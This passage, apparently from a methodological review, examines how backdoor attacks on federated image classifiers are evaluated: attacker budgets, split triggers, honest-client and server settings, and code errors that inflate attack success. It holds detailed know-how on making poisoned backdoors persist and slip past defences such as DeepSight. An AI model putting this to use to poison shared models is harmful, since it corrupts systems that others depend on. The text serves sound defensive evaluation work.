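| Recommended; separate tuning, no limit | 81.9% | 16.7% | 13 rounds | 83.4% |
| Recommended; separate tuning, limited damage | 80.2% | 18.8% | 13 rounds | 83.4% |
| Recommended; joint search, no limit | 85.3% | About 11% | 3 rounds | 79.8% |
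| Recommended; joint search, limited damage | 74.7% | 23.0% | 14 rounds | 84.0% |

Which attacker is strongest depends on the measure. The joint search with no limit had the highest ASR during the attack among the retuned attackers, but the limited joint search left a longer-lasting backdoor. The paper's summary reports reductions of 10.3 points during the attack, 51.5 points afterwards and 98.6% in lifespan for its strongest attacker, but the first figure comes from the unlimited search and the other two from the limited one.

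Under the original settings, the backdoor lasted for all 1,000 rounds of the follow-up, so its true lifespan may be longer and the true reduction larger than 98.6%. But even with the recommended settings, A3FL worked on at least three quarters of triggered images while the attackers were present, so these settings offer little protection to an operator who can't remove the attackers.

For the other attacks, the unlimited joint search lowered the ASR of Chameleon from 72.3% with the original settings to 12.3%, and that of DarkFed from 22.4% to 16.7%. The ASR of FCBA fell from 52.6% to 3.4%, but this is not evidence of protection, because the attack had also reduced the model's clean accuracy to 11.6%, close to random guessing. Lachnit and Karame report an average reduction of 31.3 points for this attacker, including FCBA. Without FCBA, the average is about 25 points.

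The recommended settings also require more computation than the paper suggests. Lachnit and Karame conclude that total computation increases little or not at all, because the settings reached 80% clean accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. But at ten epochs per round, a client that took part in all 164 rounds would make 1,640 passes over its data, compared with 494 at two epochs per round over 247 rounds. This is more than three times as much local computation, which matters on phones.

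Only an attacker who controls the client's training software can retune its settings. An attacker who can only poison data must use the honest clients' settings, so raising the number of epochs strengthens both the attacker and the honest clients. In *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared training all clients for one local epoch with training them for several, and most backdoor attacks did better with several. They scored attacks on ASR and clean accuracy combined and averaged over many defences, so the comparison is indirect. An evaluation should still specify which clients' epochs it changed.

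### Whether to assume a well-tuned operator

If the honest clients' training settings can weaken an attack this much, an evaluation that uses settings robust to backdoors may understate the risk to systems that use other settings. Most operators probably tune for accuracy and never measure vulnerability to backdoors.

*Mithridates* (Bagdasarian and Shmatikov, 2023) describes a tool that searches for training settings. It compares how much poisoning a simple artificial backdoor needs when settings are tuned for accuracy alone and when they are tuned for both accuracy and resistance to backdoors. In a centrally trained CIFAR-10 model, adding resistance as a goal raised the requirement from 0.006% of the training data to 0.032%, or from 3 images to 16, and lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 86.5%. In a federated version, the share of participants that an attacker had to compromise rose from 4% to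 9%, and accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.4%. The federated search also adjusted the server's learning rate and added clipping and noise at the server, so the honest clients' training settings account for only part of the increase.

Lachnit and Karame's Chameleon results support the same objection. Clean accuracy after the attack was 90.5% with the original settings and about 87% with the recommended ones. An operator who cared only about accuracy would choose the original settings and get the stronger backdoor.

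Many published settings are poor for accuracy as well as robustness. For DarkFed, the recommended settings lowered the attack success rate during the attack and raised clean accuracy after it from 85.1% to 86.9%. No sensible operator would prefer the original settings, so an evaluation that used them would overstate the risk.

Each argument is right about a different kind of operator, so an evaluation should run two sets of honest settings. The first set should be tuned for clean accuracy with no attacker present, before anyone has seen an ASR. It represents an ordinary operator and rules out settings that nobody would choose. The second set should be tuned for accuracy and robustness together. The difference between the two sets of results shows how much an operator could gain by also tuning for robustness. Attackers with control over training should retune for each set.

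Evaluators should also test the robust settings against at least one attack that wasn't used to choose them. Lachnit and Karame chose their configuration using the same four attacks on which they reported its success, and IBA's different response suggests that the configuration won't work against every attack. They also tested only image classification, so finding settings for a language model requires a separate search.

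All honest clients should use the same settings within a run. When Lachnit and Karame let each client choose its own at random, training failed in four of six cases, with clean accuracy below 25%. A high ASR in such an experiment would be little evidence that the attack succeeds against a working system.

### The server's learning rate

The server's own learning rate, $\eta_s$, scales the averaged update:

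$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_s \sum_{k \in S_t} w_k \Delta_k$$

Standard FedAvg uses a server learning rate of 1. Unlike the honest clients' learning rate, the server learning rate scales honest and malicious updates equally, so it changes how far the model moves each round but not the attackers' share of the average.

This explains the trade-off that Dao and colleagues found between fast injection and fast fading. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

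If the updates stay similar, ten rounds at a server learning rate of 0.1 move the model about as far as one round at a rate of 1. A 300-round window at the lower rate may therefore be equivalent to 30 rounds at the higher one. The attacker's opportunities can differ greatly between two papers with the same window, so comparing their backdoor lifespans in rounds would be misleading. A single-shot attack also needs an update ten times as large to replace the global model at a rate of 0.1 as at a rate of 1.

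Papers don't always make the server rate clear. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that several papers claiming to use FedAvg describe or implement a related method, FedOpt, with its server rate set to 1. This gives the same result as FedAvg when the weights are equal, but changing the rate changes the experiment.

A mistake in the averaging rule can have the same effect. DarkFed's version of FedAvg divides the sum of the updates by the total number of clients instead of the number taking part in the round. Lachnit and Karame traced this to an error in the original FedAvg paper, which a later revision corrected. In DarkFed's experiments, all 20 clients join every round, so the two numbers are equal. In a simulation that samples 10 of 100 clients, the same code would have the effect of a server learning rate of 0.1.

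### Weighting clients and dividing the data

Papers also differ in how they weight each client's update. According to Dao and colleagues, the IBA and EdgeCase papers weight clients by dataset size, while those on model replacement, DBA and 3DFed weight them equally. Suppose nine honest clients hold 500 images each and a malicious one holds 1,500. The malicious update gets 10% of the total weight if clients are weighted equally, but 25% if they are weighted by dataset size.

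If the real server weights clients' updates by dataset size, a test with equal weights leaves out the risk that attackers exaggerate the size of their datasets. Evaluators should use the server's weighting rule and state whether attackers in the test can do this.

The effect of weighting depends on how the experimenter divides the data. Usually, for each class, the simulator draws the clients' shares from a Dirichlet distribution. The table shows how much the distribution's parameter matters when 100 clients divide the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A client averages 50 images per class and 500 in total, and the last two columns give the calculated standard deviations of these counts.

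| Dirichlet parameter | Used by | Images per class | Total images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | BackdoorIndicator, a defence | 109 | 343 |
| 0.5 | DBA, EdgeCase, IBA, Dao and colleagues | 70 | 220 |
| 0.9 | Model replacement, 3DFed, A3FL, Lachnit and Karame | 52 | 165 |

A lower parameter makes both the class mix and the dataset sizes more uneven across clients, so weighting clients by dataset size matters more. Some simulators instead draw a class mix for each client and keep the datasets equal in size. The same parameter value then produces a different division of the data, so a paper has to report the procedure as well as the value.

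Uneven data could help or hinder a backdoor. Honest updates may point in more varied directions and partly cancel out, which leaves malicious updates with more influence. But a compromised client may hold few images of the classes it needs for the attack. How the model forgets the backdoor also depends on which honest clients have images that resemble the triggered ones.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared evenly divided data with data divided using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, and found that ASR could rise or fall on the uneven data. With several local epochs, the fixed patch's ASR on MNIST rose from 63.0% to 90.2%, while DBA's fell from 59.1% to 35.7%. On CIFAR-10, both rose by about six percentage points. These figures are averages over many defences, some of which work worse on uneven data, so they don't isolate the effect on the attack itself.

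*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) reports a similar dependence on the server's rule for untargeted-style model poisoning, in a system where clients add noise to protect their privacy. More uneven data generally made the model more vulnerable, but not necessarily when the server used a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging. This is probably because compromised clients with unbalanced data send unusual updates, which a trimmed mean tends to discard.

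An evaluator who doesn't know how unevenly the real data are split among clients should test at least two Dirichlet parameters, or use a dataset with a natural division, such as FEMNIST, which can be divided by writer. Each run should also record how many images of each class the compromised clients received, because with five attackers and a parameter of 0.2, the random split could give them several times as much data in one run as in another.

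## Comparing attacks that have equal resources

Two attacks tested against the same server and honest clients can still have unequal resources. If one has more compromised clients, poisons more images or trains for longer, the comparison measures those advantages along with the attack's method. The best-documented case is DBA, which gives each attacker one piece of the trigger. Its reputation for being stronger than an ordinary fixed patch comes mainly from a comparison of four DBA attackers with one fixed-patch attacker.

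### What the attacker's budget contains

Lian and colleagues describe an attacker's budget with five quantities:

$$\mathcal{B} = (|\mathcal{M}|,\ U,\ P,\ \Omega,\ Q)$$

Here $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of compromised clients, $U$ is the number of malicious updates they submit, and $P$ is the number of poisoned samples used to produce those updates. $\Omega$ is the updates' total weight in the server's averages, and $Q$ is the total number of trigger pixels in the poisoned samples. Two attacks are update-matched if they have the same $U$, $P$ and $\Omega$. They are pixel-matched if they have the same $U$ and $Q$.

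A split trigger can't satisfy both conditions at once. Take a trigger made of four bars of six pixels each, or 24 pixels in all, and suppose that each attacker sends one update:

| Attack | Updates | Poisoned images | Trigger pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four attackers, complete trigger on 100 images each | 4 | 400 | 9,600 |
| Four attackers, one piece on 100 images each | 4 | 400 | 2,400 |
| Four attackers, complete trigger on 25 images each | 4 | 100 | 2,400 |
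| One attacker, complete trigger on 100 images | 1 | 100 | 2,400 |

If attackers split a trigger of $s$ pixels into $k$ equal pieces, $P$ poisoned images contain $Ps/k$ trigger pixels when each image has one piece and $Ps$ when each has the complete trigger. To use the same number of trigger pixels as the split attack, attackers with the complete trigger have to poison $P/k$ images instead of $P$.

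Update matching is closer to a real attacker's choice, because compromising clients takes a lot of effort and adding trigger pixels takes none. Pixel matching helps check whether a split trigger does worse only because the model is trained on less of it.

### Four attackers against one

When Xie and colleagues introduced DBA, they matched the number of trigger pixels to within 4% but not the number of attackers. Their comparison corresponds to the second and fourth rows of the table above. In the repeated attacks, the DBA attackers together supplied 40% of each average, while the single attacker supplied 10%. In the single-shot attacks, the DBA attackers sent enlarged updates in four different rounds, and the single attacker sent one. Fifty rounds later, DBA still had an ASR of 89% on MNIST, compared with 21% for the single attacker.

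The same imbalance affects the claim that DBA is better at evading defences. Xie and colleagues tested it against FoolsGold, a rule that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. On MNIST, DBA reached an ASR of 91.6% by round 30, compared with only 2.9% for the single attacker. But FoolsGold gave almost full weight to every attacker, so the four DBA attackers had a combined weight of 3.98 and the single attacker had 1.00. The experiment therefore can't show whether splitting the trigger made the updates harder to detect.

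An appendix to the paper reports a fairer test, in which the single attacker also injected four times. Each of its updates used a quarter as many poisoned samples, to keep the total number of poisoned pixels equal. When this was done by lowering the share of poisoned samples in each batch, DBA did better on MNIST and a dataset of loan records, but the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. When it was done by giving the single attacker a quarter of its data for each update, DBA lasted longer on all three image datasets.

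Xie and colleagues considered this test not totally fair, because one client had to attack four times. One client does need longer to attack four times than four clients need to attack once each. If the server draws 10 of 100 clients per round, it takes 40 rounds on average to select one particular client four times, but only about 20 to select each of four clients at least once. However, this advantage comes from controlling four clients, and the attackers would have it whether or not they split the trigger.

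### Equal numbers of attackers

Later comparisons gave a very different picture. Dao and colleagues gave every attack the same share of clients, under random participation, and kept the assembled DBA trigger the same size as the fixed patch. Under FedAvg, the split trigger did much worse:

| Dataset | Fixed patch, ASR | DBA, ASR | Fixed patch, lifespan | DBA, lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 37.8% | 263 rounds | 0 rounds |
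| FEMNIST | 65.2% | 0.2% | 48 rounds | 0 rounds |

They attribute this to random participation, saying that the pieces reinforce one another much less when the server selects the attackers at different times.

Vuillod and colleagues point instead to the number of attackers. DBA's original experiments used four times as many attackers as the baseline because each DBA attacker poisons only a quarter of the trigger's pixels. Later papers, including the one on A3FL, did not provide the extra attackers, and DBA's backdoor built up more slowly in their tests. Vuillod and colleagues still gave every attack five compromised clients in their own experiments, and each DBA attacker chose one of the trigger's four pieces at random every round.

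It was reasonable to give DBA and the fixed patch the same number of attackers. If DBA needs four times as many attackers to match a fixed patch, it uses attackers inefficiently, and an evaluation should show this. Giving it the extra attackers would bring back the flaw in the original comparison. However, using equal numbers does not isolate the effect of splitting the trigger if the attackers' training suits one trigger better than the other.

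Very few papers have tried to isolate that effect. None of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed compared a split trigger with the complete trigger using the same attackers for both. Some later designs make the imbalance worse. FCBA needs 14 attackers to cover every combination of trigger pieces, so comparing it with the usual four-attacker DBA also changes the number of attackers.

They found similar gaps in the 15 papers that use DBA as a baseline. Four do not report how many clients run DBA, and only one says whether those clients enlarge their updates. One paper deliberately includes a complete-trigger attack with as many attackers as DBA, and three others include one by coincidence, but none of the four presents it as a comparison with DBA.

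### Separating the attackers from the pieces

Lian and colleagues then ran the missing comparison, using three versions of the attack. In the first, one of the attacker's four clients used the complete trigger and the other three trained honestly. In the second, all four used the complete trigger. In the third, each of the four used one piece of it. With everything else held equal, the difference between the first two versions measures the effect of extra attacking clients, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of splitting the trigger.

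The project consisted of 875 runs. The main experiment had 510 runs, with settings fixed in advance. The researchers added the other 365 after seeing its results and label them exploratory. The table gives the mean ASR over five seeds in the main experiment, with random participation and no defence. The first figure in each cell is for the end of the attack window, and the second is for 100 honest rounds later.

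| Dataset and network | One attacker, complete trigger | Four attackers, complete trigger | Four attackers, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5%, 17.2% | 87.0%, 53.2% | 86.4%, 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3%, 23.7% | 81.1%, 60.8% | 75.4%, 44.3% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 41.5%, 18.4% | 92.0%, 67.3% | 36.0%, 29.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 29.9%, 19.0% | 94.4%, 79.3% | 40.6%, 25.3% |
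| MNIST, fully connected | 86.7%, 81.6% | 99.3%, 97.5% | 100.0%, 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 63.9%, 62.3% | 97.8%, 96.1% | 99.4%, 98.2% |

The middle column shows that most of DBA's advantage over a single attacker came from having four attackers. On CIFAR-10, four attackers who all used the complete trigger did at least as well as four who split it. The first and last columns alone would suggest that DBA is the stronger attack, as the original paper concluded. In those columns, four attackers with pieces beat one attacker with the complete trigger in every row except MNIST with the small convolutional network, and they were ahead there too 100 rounds later.

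Adding attackers raised the ASR in every seed across 30 combinations of dataset, network, participation scheme, number of attackers and time of measurement. The average increase ranged from 7.5 percentage points, in a setting where a single attacker was already close to the maximum ASR, to 83.4 points, in a test with 14 attackers. With four attackers, the largest average increase was 64.6 points. When both versions were tuned equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by between -16.5 and +18.5 points.

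These two ranges overlap, so adding attackers doesn't always matter more than splitting the trigger. But within the same setting, adding attackers usually had a clearly larger effect. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, going from one attacker to four added 36.0 points after 100 honest rounds, while splitting the trigger subtracted 9.6.

The result also depends on which resources are matched. In that setting, the split trigger was 0.6 points behind at the end of the window when the attacks used the same number of updates and samples, but 5.8 points ahead when they used the same number of trigger pixels. After 100 honest rounds, it was 1.5 points behind even with equal pixels.

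### Equal tuning

The range for splitting leaves out the two small convolutional networks, where the split trigger appeared to do very badly. On MNIST, it was 56.1 points behind the complete trigger at the end of the window. The cause was the number of epochs the attackers trained for in each round. Lian and colleagues had considered two, four and six epochs, and chose the smallest number that let four attackers using the complete trigger reach an ASR of 90%. Two epochs were enough for the complete trigger, but the model often didn't learn the split trigger at all.

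They later repeated the test with more local training for both triggers. The table gives the split trigger's ASR minus the complete trigger's at the end of the window, in percentage points:

| Attackers' local epochs | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | -56.1 | -53.8 |
| 4 | -11.2 | +0.3 |
| 6 | +1.6 | +0.8 |

Almost all of the difference came from one setting, which had been chosen to suit the complete trigger. Equal tuning should therefore give each attack the same range of values to search and the same number of trial runs, then use the values that work best for each attack, even if they differ. The trial runs should use seeds that don't appear in the results, as Lian and colleagues did by reserving one seed for calibration.

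The same problem may affect their estimates of how much extra attackers help. They never retuned the single attacker, which also trained for two epochs on the small networks and might have done better with six. On CIFAR-10, all the attackers trained for six epochs, the most that anyone tried. The gains of about 35 points on CIFAR-10 are therefore probably a better guide to the effect of extra attackers than the larger gains on the small networks.

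Tuning could also explain part of DBA's failure in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, which used another small convolutional network for FEMNIST. They explain the failure by saying that DBA needs its attackers to act together, but this fits the newer results less well. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the split trigger nearly equalled the complete one even though the server selected attackers at random. On MNIST with two local epochs, the split trigger reached only 42.2% when all four attackers joined every round, against 95.8% for the complete trigger. Dao and colleagues did find that DBA improved when attackers participated under conditions like those in the original paper, but such conditions can also increase the number of malicious updates.

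The attackers may not need to act together because the pieces of the trigger work separately. Lian and colleagues tested their models on individual pieces as well as on the whole trigger. The best single piece typically reached 86% of the whole trigger's ASR in models trained on pieces, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. In 19 of 60 models trained on pieces, one piece alone reached an ASR of 80%. Splitting the trigger therefore lets the attacker activate the backdoor with a much smaller pattern, an advantage that the whole trigger's ASR doesn't measure.

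### Where the pieces go

All the results so far use DBA's standard layout, in which the four bars are close together in the top left corner of the image. In the exploratory runs, Lian and colleagues moved the same bars to the four corners. The table gives the split trigger's ASR minus that of the complete trigger in the same layout, in percentage points, after 100 honest rounds.

| Dataset and network | Bars close together | Bars in the corners |
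|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | -9.6 | +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | -16.5 | +10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale, ResNet-18 | -7.0 | +18.5 |
| GTSRB traffic signs, ResNet-18 | -1.3 | +2.6 |

In the corner layout, the split trigger had a higher ASR than the complete trigger in every seed on all four rows. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, moving the bars raised the ASR of the split trigger by 28.5 points and that of the complete trigger by only 2.3. In an intermediate layout, with the bars eight pixels apart, the split trigger's advantage was 3.8 points. In the best layout, splitting the trigger raised ASR almost half as much as going from one attacker to four.

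This contradicts Xie and colleagues, who found that the ASR was low on all three image datasets when they placed the pieces in the four corners. They suggested that convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels, couldn't connect pieces so far apart. But if each piece works almost by itself, the network doesn't have to connect them. Their test also used single-shot attacks with enlarged updates and did not include a complete trigger with the same layout, so it can't establish whether splitting the trigger caused the low ASR.

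The newer experiment doesn't settle the reason for the improvement either, because moving the bars to the corners changes both the distance between them and their position in the image. On the two small convolutional networks, the corner layout left the split trigger about 63 points behind at the end of the window, but the attackers trained for only two epochs and nobody repeated the test with more. For now, a claim that splitting helps or hurts applies only to the layout tested. A comparison has to use the same layout for the complete trigger, because otherwise it also measures the effect of position.

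Overlapping pieces can also help. On CIFAR-10, attackers who each used two of the four bars in the standard layout kept 10 to 14 points more ASR after 100 honest rounds than attackers who each used one. They did about as well as attackers who used the complete trigger, each with half as many trigger pixels. In an imitation of FCBA on CIFAR-10, using 14 attackers instead of one added 58.2 points after 100 rounds, while giving each of the 14 a different combination of pieces instead of the complete trigger added a further 9.1.

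### Reproducing DBA's original advantage

Lian and colleagues recreated DBA's single-shot attack on CIFAR-10 to check whether their conclusions applied to the original claim. Four attackers sent enlarged updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and all versions of the attack reached an ASR of 90% to 98% after round 7.

After 100 honest rounds, four attackers with pieces of the trigger were 8.5 points ahead of a single attacker that had injected once, which reproduces the advantage that Xie and colleagues reported. But four attackers with the complete trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that single attacker. A single attacker that injected the complete trigger four times was 6.1 points behind the four with the complete trigger and 6.7 points ahead of the four with pieces. The original attack lasted longer because it made more injections.

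The partial reproduction matched the size of the enlarged updates, but every client used a learning rate of 0.01, well below the original rates. One run with the single attacker also failed, so comparisons with that attacker use four seeds.

The evidence for a general effect of extra attackers is stronger than the evidence about layouts, retuning or the original attack, which comes only from the exploratory runs. Even in the main experiment, a single comparison has a two-sided p-value of 0.0625 when all five seeds show an effect in the same direction. The experiments cover only visible patches in images, split into at most four pieces and tested mostly under FedAvg. They do not test split triggers in text or graphs, or triggers that the attacker keeps optimising during training.

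### Control of the client and shared data

Attacks other than DBA have also been compared unequally. An attacker who can change a client's updates has a large advantage over one who can only poison its data. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment on next-word prediction with 80,000 participants, model replacement needed 8 compromised clients to reach a backdoor accuracy of 50%, while data poisoning needed 400.

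Comparing model replacement with data poisoning at the same number of clients would show that model replacement is stronger, but not whether its advantage justifies the harder break-in. Comparing how many clients each needs to reach the same ASR helps to answer that. The limits proposed by Shejwalkar and colleagues allow an attacker ten times as many clients for data poisoning as for model poisoning. Model replacement needed a fiftieth as many clients as data poisoning in this task, so it would still be stronger under those limits, but an attack with a smaller advantage might not be. The same test would be useful for comparing Neurotoxin with a fixed patch.

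Compromised clients may also share data. Dao and colleagues found that in some papers, including those on model replacement, Neurotoxin and Chameleon, all the attackers had the same dataset, although few papers had considered whether this mattered. When they tested Neurotoxin and Chameleon on CIFAR-10, the results depended on whether the attackers had shared or separate datasets. They explain that attackers with different data send updates that point in different directions. For example, each Neurotoxin attacker may restrict its changes to a different set of parameters. Together, the attackers then alter more of the parameters that honest clients use, so honest training removes the backdoor more easily.

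Sharing data may be realistic, since someone who controls several devices could copy the same images to all of them. But it requires additional access and communication, and it changes what the number of poisoned samples means. Ten attackers who each poison the same 100 images have 1,000 poisoned samples but only 100 distinct ones. An evaluation should report both numbers and use the same data-sharing arrangement for every attack.

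### Computing time and plain baselines

The five-part budget omits computing time, which matters for the comparison even if the server sets no deadline. In the tests by Vuillod and colleagues, A3FL took more than 20 times as long to run as a fixed patch. Clients in those tests trained for two epochs per round, so a fixed-patch attacker with the same time could have trained for about 40. The experiments on the small networks show how much an attack's success can change with extra local training, although 40 epochs might also reduce the model's ordinary accuracy.

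To compare attacks given equal time, an evaluator can measure each attack's time per round and add a version of the fixed-patch attack that may train for as long as the slowest attack takes. If the slower attack still performs better, its advantage comes from its method and not from the extra time. The extra training requires control of the client's software, so the evaluator should report this version separately from one that only poisons data.

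Such a test needs a simple baseline, which papers sometimes omit. Vuillod and colleagues note that the A3FL paper never compared its attack with a basic fixed patch. Dao and colleagues made this comparison and found that A3FL's advantage depended on the dataset. A3FL had a far higher ASR than the fixed patch on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, the fixed patch had the higher ASR (65.2% against 60.1%) and lasted slightly longer (48 rounds against 40). Dao and colleagues suggest that small greyscale images leave less room for optimising a trigger.

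Evaluating an attack requires comparing it with strong competitors, not only with a plain baseline. In the conditions that Lian and colleagues examined, none of their 19 studies compares its attack's persistence with Neurotoxin's, Chameleon's or IBA's on a matched schedule. Those attacks need only one client at a time, so they are the obvious comparison for testing whether coordinating several clients is worth the effort.

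The competing attack also has to work properly. Lian and colleagues tested a single-attacker version of Neurotoxin, and it did 8.3 points worse than an ordinary single attacker at the end of the window on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They warn that their adaptation may be weaker than the tuned original. Reproducing a result from the original paper first would help an evaluator tell whether poor performance comes from the attack itself or from the adaptation.

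## Checking the code and the success rate before any poisoning

An attack's original code can contain errors, and an evaluator who uses that code to reproduce the original result will reproduce the errors too. The first version of *BackFed*, by Dao and colleagues, reports four problems in the published code for attacks and their tests. In the abstract of the 2026 version, they write that errors in several official codebases inflate the attacks' reported performance. Neither the first version nor that abstract gives before-and-after figures, so a reviewer has to work out whether each error raises or lowers the result, and by how much.

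### Triggers added after normalisation

Image classifiers rarely train on raw pixel values. The software scales each colour channel to between 0 and 1, then usually subtracts the channel's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Dao and colleagues found that most attacks add the trigger to $z$, after transformations such as this one. But when someone uses the finished model, the software normalises an image that already contains the trigger, so a test should add the trigger to $x$.

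The mistake can change the trigger's colour. In a common set of normalisation values for CIFAR-10, $\mu$ is between 0.44 and 0.50 and $\sigma$ is about 0.2. With these values, a patch meant to be white but set to 1 after normalisation has a brightness of 0.65 to 0.69 in the real image, which is light grey. *Color Matters* (2026) compared trigger colours with the rest of the federated training held fixed and found that colour affects success, so the error could help or hurt the attack. For triggers that shift every pixel slightly, a limit of 0.1 applied after normalisation allows a change of only about 0.02 in the real image, so the attack is weaker than its stated limit suggests.

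During training, the order matters less if the attacker controls the client's software, because they can insert the trigger at any stage. An attacker who can only poison data has to put the trigger in the stored image.

A reviewer can detect the error by saving the triggered test images as ordinary image files, loading them the way the system loads any other image, and recomputing the ASR on the same model. A fall in ASR shows how much of the reported success depended on inputs that no user could supply. Measuring how well a corrected attack would do requires training again, since the model learned a slightly different trigger.

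### The clipping range in A3FL

A3FL optimises its trigger, so the code needs a limit on the values the trigger can take. According to Dao and colleagues, the official code clips poisoned inputs to between -2 and 2, which they call impossible because normalised inputs must lie between 0 and 1. That reason is wrong for images normalised with a mean and standard deviation. The valid range for each channel is then

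$$\frac{0-\mu}{\sigma} \le z \le \frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Whether clipping at -2 and 2 is an error depends on what the code did to the images beforehand:

| Preprocessing on CIFAR-10 | Valid range | Effect of clipping at -2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling to 0 to 1 only | 0 to 1 | The trigger can be darker than black or brighter than white |
| Mean and deviation, with $\sigma$ about 0.20 | At least -2.2 to 2.5 in every channel | The trigger can't reach full black or white, a small handicap |
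| Mean and deviation, with $\sigma$ about 0.25 | Roughly -2 to 2 | Nearly correct, though one channel can fall slightly below black |

Only the first case would give the attacker a large, unrealistic advantage. In the second, clipping the whole image would also dull its darkest and brightest pixels, and this change could act as a faint extra trigger.

The algorithm in Zhang and colleagues' A3FL paper updates the trigger repeatedly without a clipping step, so the trigger's permitted range depends on the code.

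Dao and colleagues say that A3FL became significantly less effective when they fixed the error, but don't say by how much. The drop also depends on the fix. A correct fix would add the trigger before normalisation and limit it to valid pixel values. Clipping normalised values to between 0 and 1 would instead confine the trigger to about a fifth of the brightness range, so the correction itself would weaken the attack.

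The error is unlikely to explain all of A3FL's success. In BackFed's tests, which presumably include the fix, the attack still reached an ASR of 96.9% on CIFAR-10. Those tests compromised 10% of clients, however, and the error could matter more at the 5% used in the original paper. A reviewer could measure its effect by running the attack with the original and corrected limits, using the same clients and random draws. Converting the trigger back to pixel values with $x = \mu + \sigma z$ would show whether every value lies between 0 and 1.

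### A faulty defence in the 3DFed code

3DFed tests its attack against DeepSight, a defence that groups similar updates and discards groups that seem to contain a backdoor. Dao and colleagues found mistakes in the function that calculates distances between groups, which they say badly impaired DeepSight's ability to detect malicious updates. An error like this inflates the attack's ASR against DeepSight but does not affect its results under plain FedAvg.

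A reviewer can catch an error in the distance function by testing it on a few points whose distances are easy to work out by hand. The reviewer then runs the whole defence against an attack it was reported to stop.

A low detection rate alone doesn't prove that the code is wrong. In BackFed's implementation, DeepSight caught 93.7% of malicious updates from the fixed-patch attack on FEMNIST but only 10.4% on CIFAR-10. Of the updates it flagged on CIFAR-10 in rounds with attackers, 6.7% were malicious, compared with about 15% expected from flagging at random, given how often the server would draw attackers. DeepSight itself may misclassify honest clients as attackers on this dataset, or the new implementation may have an error. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their code could contain errors, including in triggers and in the clustering that some defences use.

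### Poisoned images that return in the test

Dao and colleagues report that Neurotoxin's code uses the same dataset for poisoned training and for testing. The measured attack success rate then partly reflects whether the model has memorised particular images, and the measured lifespan reflects how long that memorisation lasts. The bias should be largest when the trigger is a natural feature found in a few photographs. A model that has learned a fixed patch from thousands of images will probably respond to it in new ones too.

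Before adding any trigger, a reviewer can compute a digital fingerprint of each original image and look for matches between the two sets. Measuring the ASR on fresh images then shows how large the bias is. Evaluators can also prevent the problem when they divide the data. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which uses simple drawings, clients receive only drawings numbered 10,000 or above, and the test set contains none of the clients' data. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of backdoors in systems that detect network intrusions, uses a script to check that no data leaks between sets.

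Neurotoxin's test also covers only one source class, which the attacker wants the model to classify as one target class. Most other studies try to make the model classify images from every other class as the target. Using a single source class is legitimate, but on CIFAR-10 it means measuring the ASR on 1,000 test images from one class instead of 9,000 from nine, so evaluators shouldn't put the two rates in the same column of a results table.

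### Settings that never take effect

Some errors are in configuration files, and the program runs normally but does not do what the experimenter intended. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports one in BackdoorBench, a benchmark for backdoors in centrally trained models. For three of its 16 attacks, the learning rate was first due to fall at epoch 100, but training ended after 100 epochs. The original attacks trained for 600 to 1,000 epochs, and the benchmark had shortened the run without adjusting the learning-rate schedule.

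The effect was large enough to change a conclusion. On control models trained with one of these schedules, fine-tuning and related defences appeared to raise clean accuracy by 1.84 points. With a schedule that worked, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. The apparent gain came from the defences finishing training that the benchmark had left unfinished. Logging the learning rate each client actually used would expose this kind of error, which is easy to miss when reading the configuration file.

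### What a trigger does to a clean model

Even error-free code can give a misleading ASR if the trigger works on unpoisoned models. Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning had begun. They explain that optimised triggers such as IBA's can act as universal adversarial perturbations, patterns that cause a model to misclassify many different images.

The order of steps in A3FL shows how this can happen. A compromised client receives the global model and adjusts the trigger until that model tends to assign triggered images to the target class. The client then trains its own copy on poisoned data. In the first round of the attack, the global model is still clean, so the attacker is looking for an existing weakness. Any client that can read the model could do the same without sending a malicious update.

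Separating the two effects takes three measurements on the same test images, all from outside the target class. Let $e$ be the share that a clean model assigns to the target class without the trigger, $c$ the share it assigns there with the trigger, and $p$ the poisoned model's share with the trigger:

$$p = e + \underbrace{(c-e)}_{\text{trigger alone}} + \underbrace{(p-c)}_{\text{added by poisoning}}$$

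The example below uses BackFed's rounded final CIFAR-10 results for the fixed patch and IBA. It assumes that IBA's trigger accounts for the 60% and that the fixed patch has no effect on a clean model. BackFed's clean model had an accuracy of 74%, so if its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign about 3% of images from other classes to the target class even without a trigger.

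| | Fixed patch | IBA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger ($e$) | 3% | 3% |
| Clean model, with trigger ($c$) | 3% | 60% |
| Poisoned model, with trigger ($p$) | 58% | 100% |
| Trigger alone adds | 0 points | 57 points |
| Poisoning adds | 55 points | 40 points |

IBA's trigger led by 57 points before poisoning started and by 42 points at the end. The narrower lead doesn't mean that IBA's poisoning worked less well, because only 40 points remained to be gained and it gained all of them. An evaluation should therefore report $c$ and $p$ as well as their difference.

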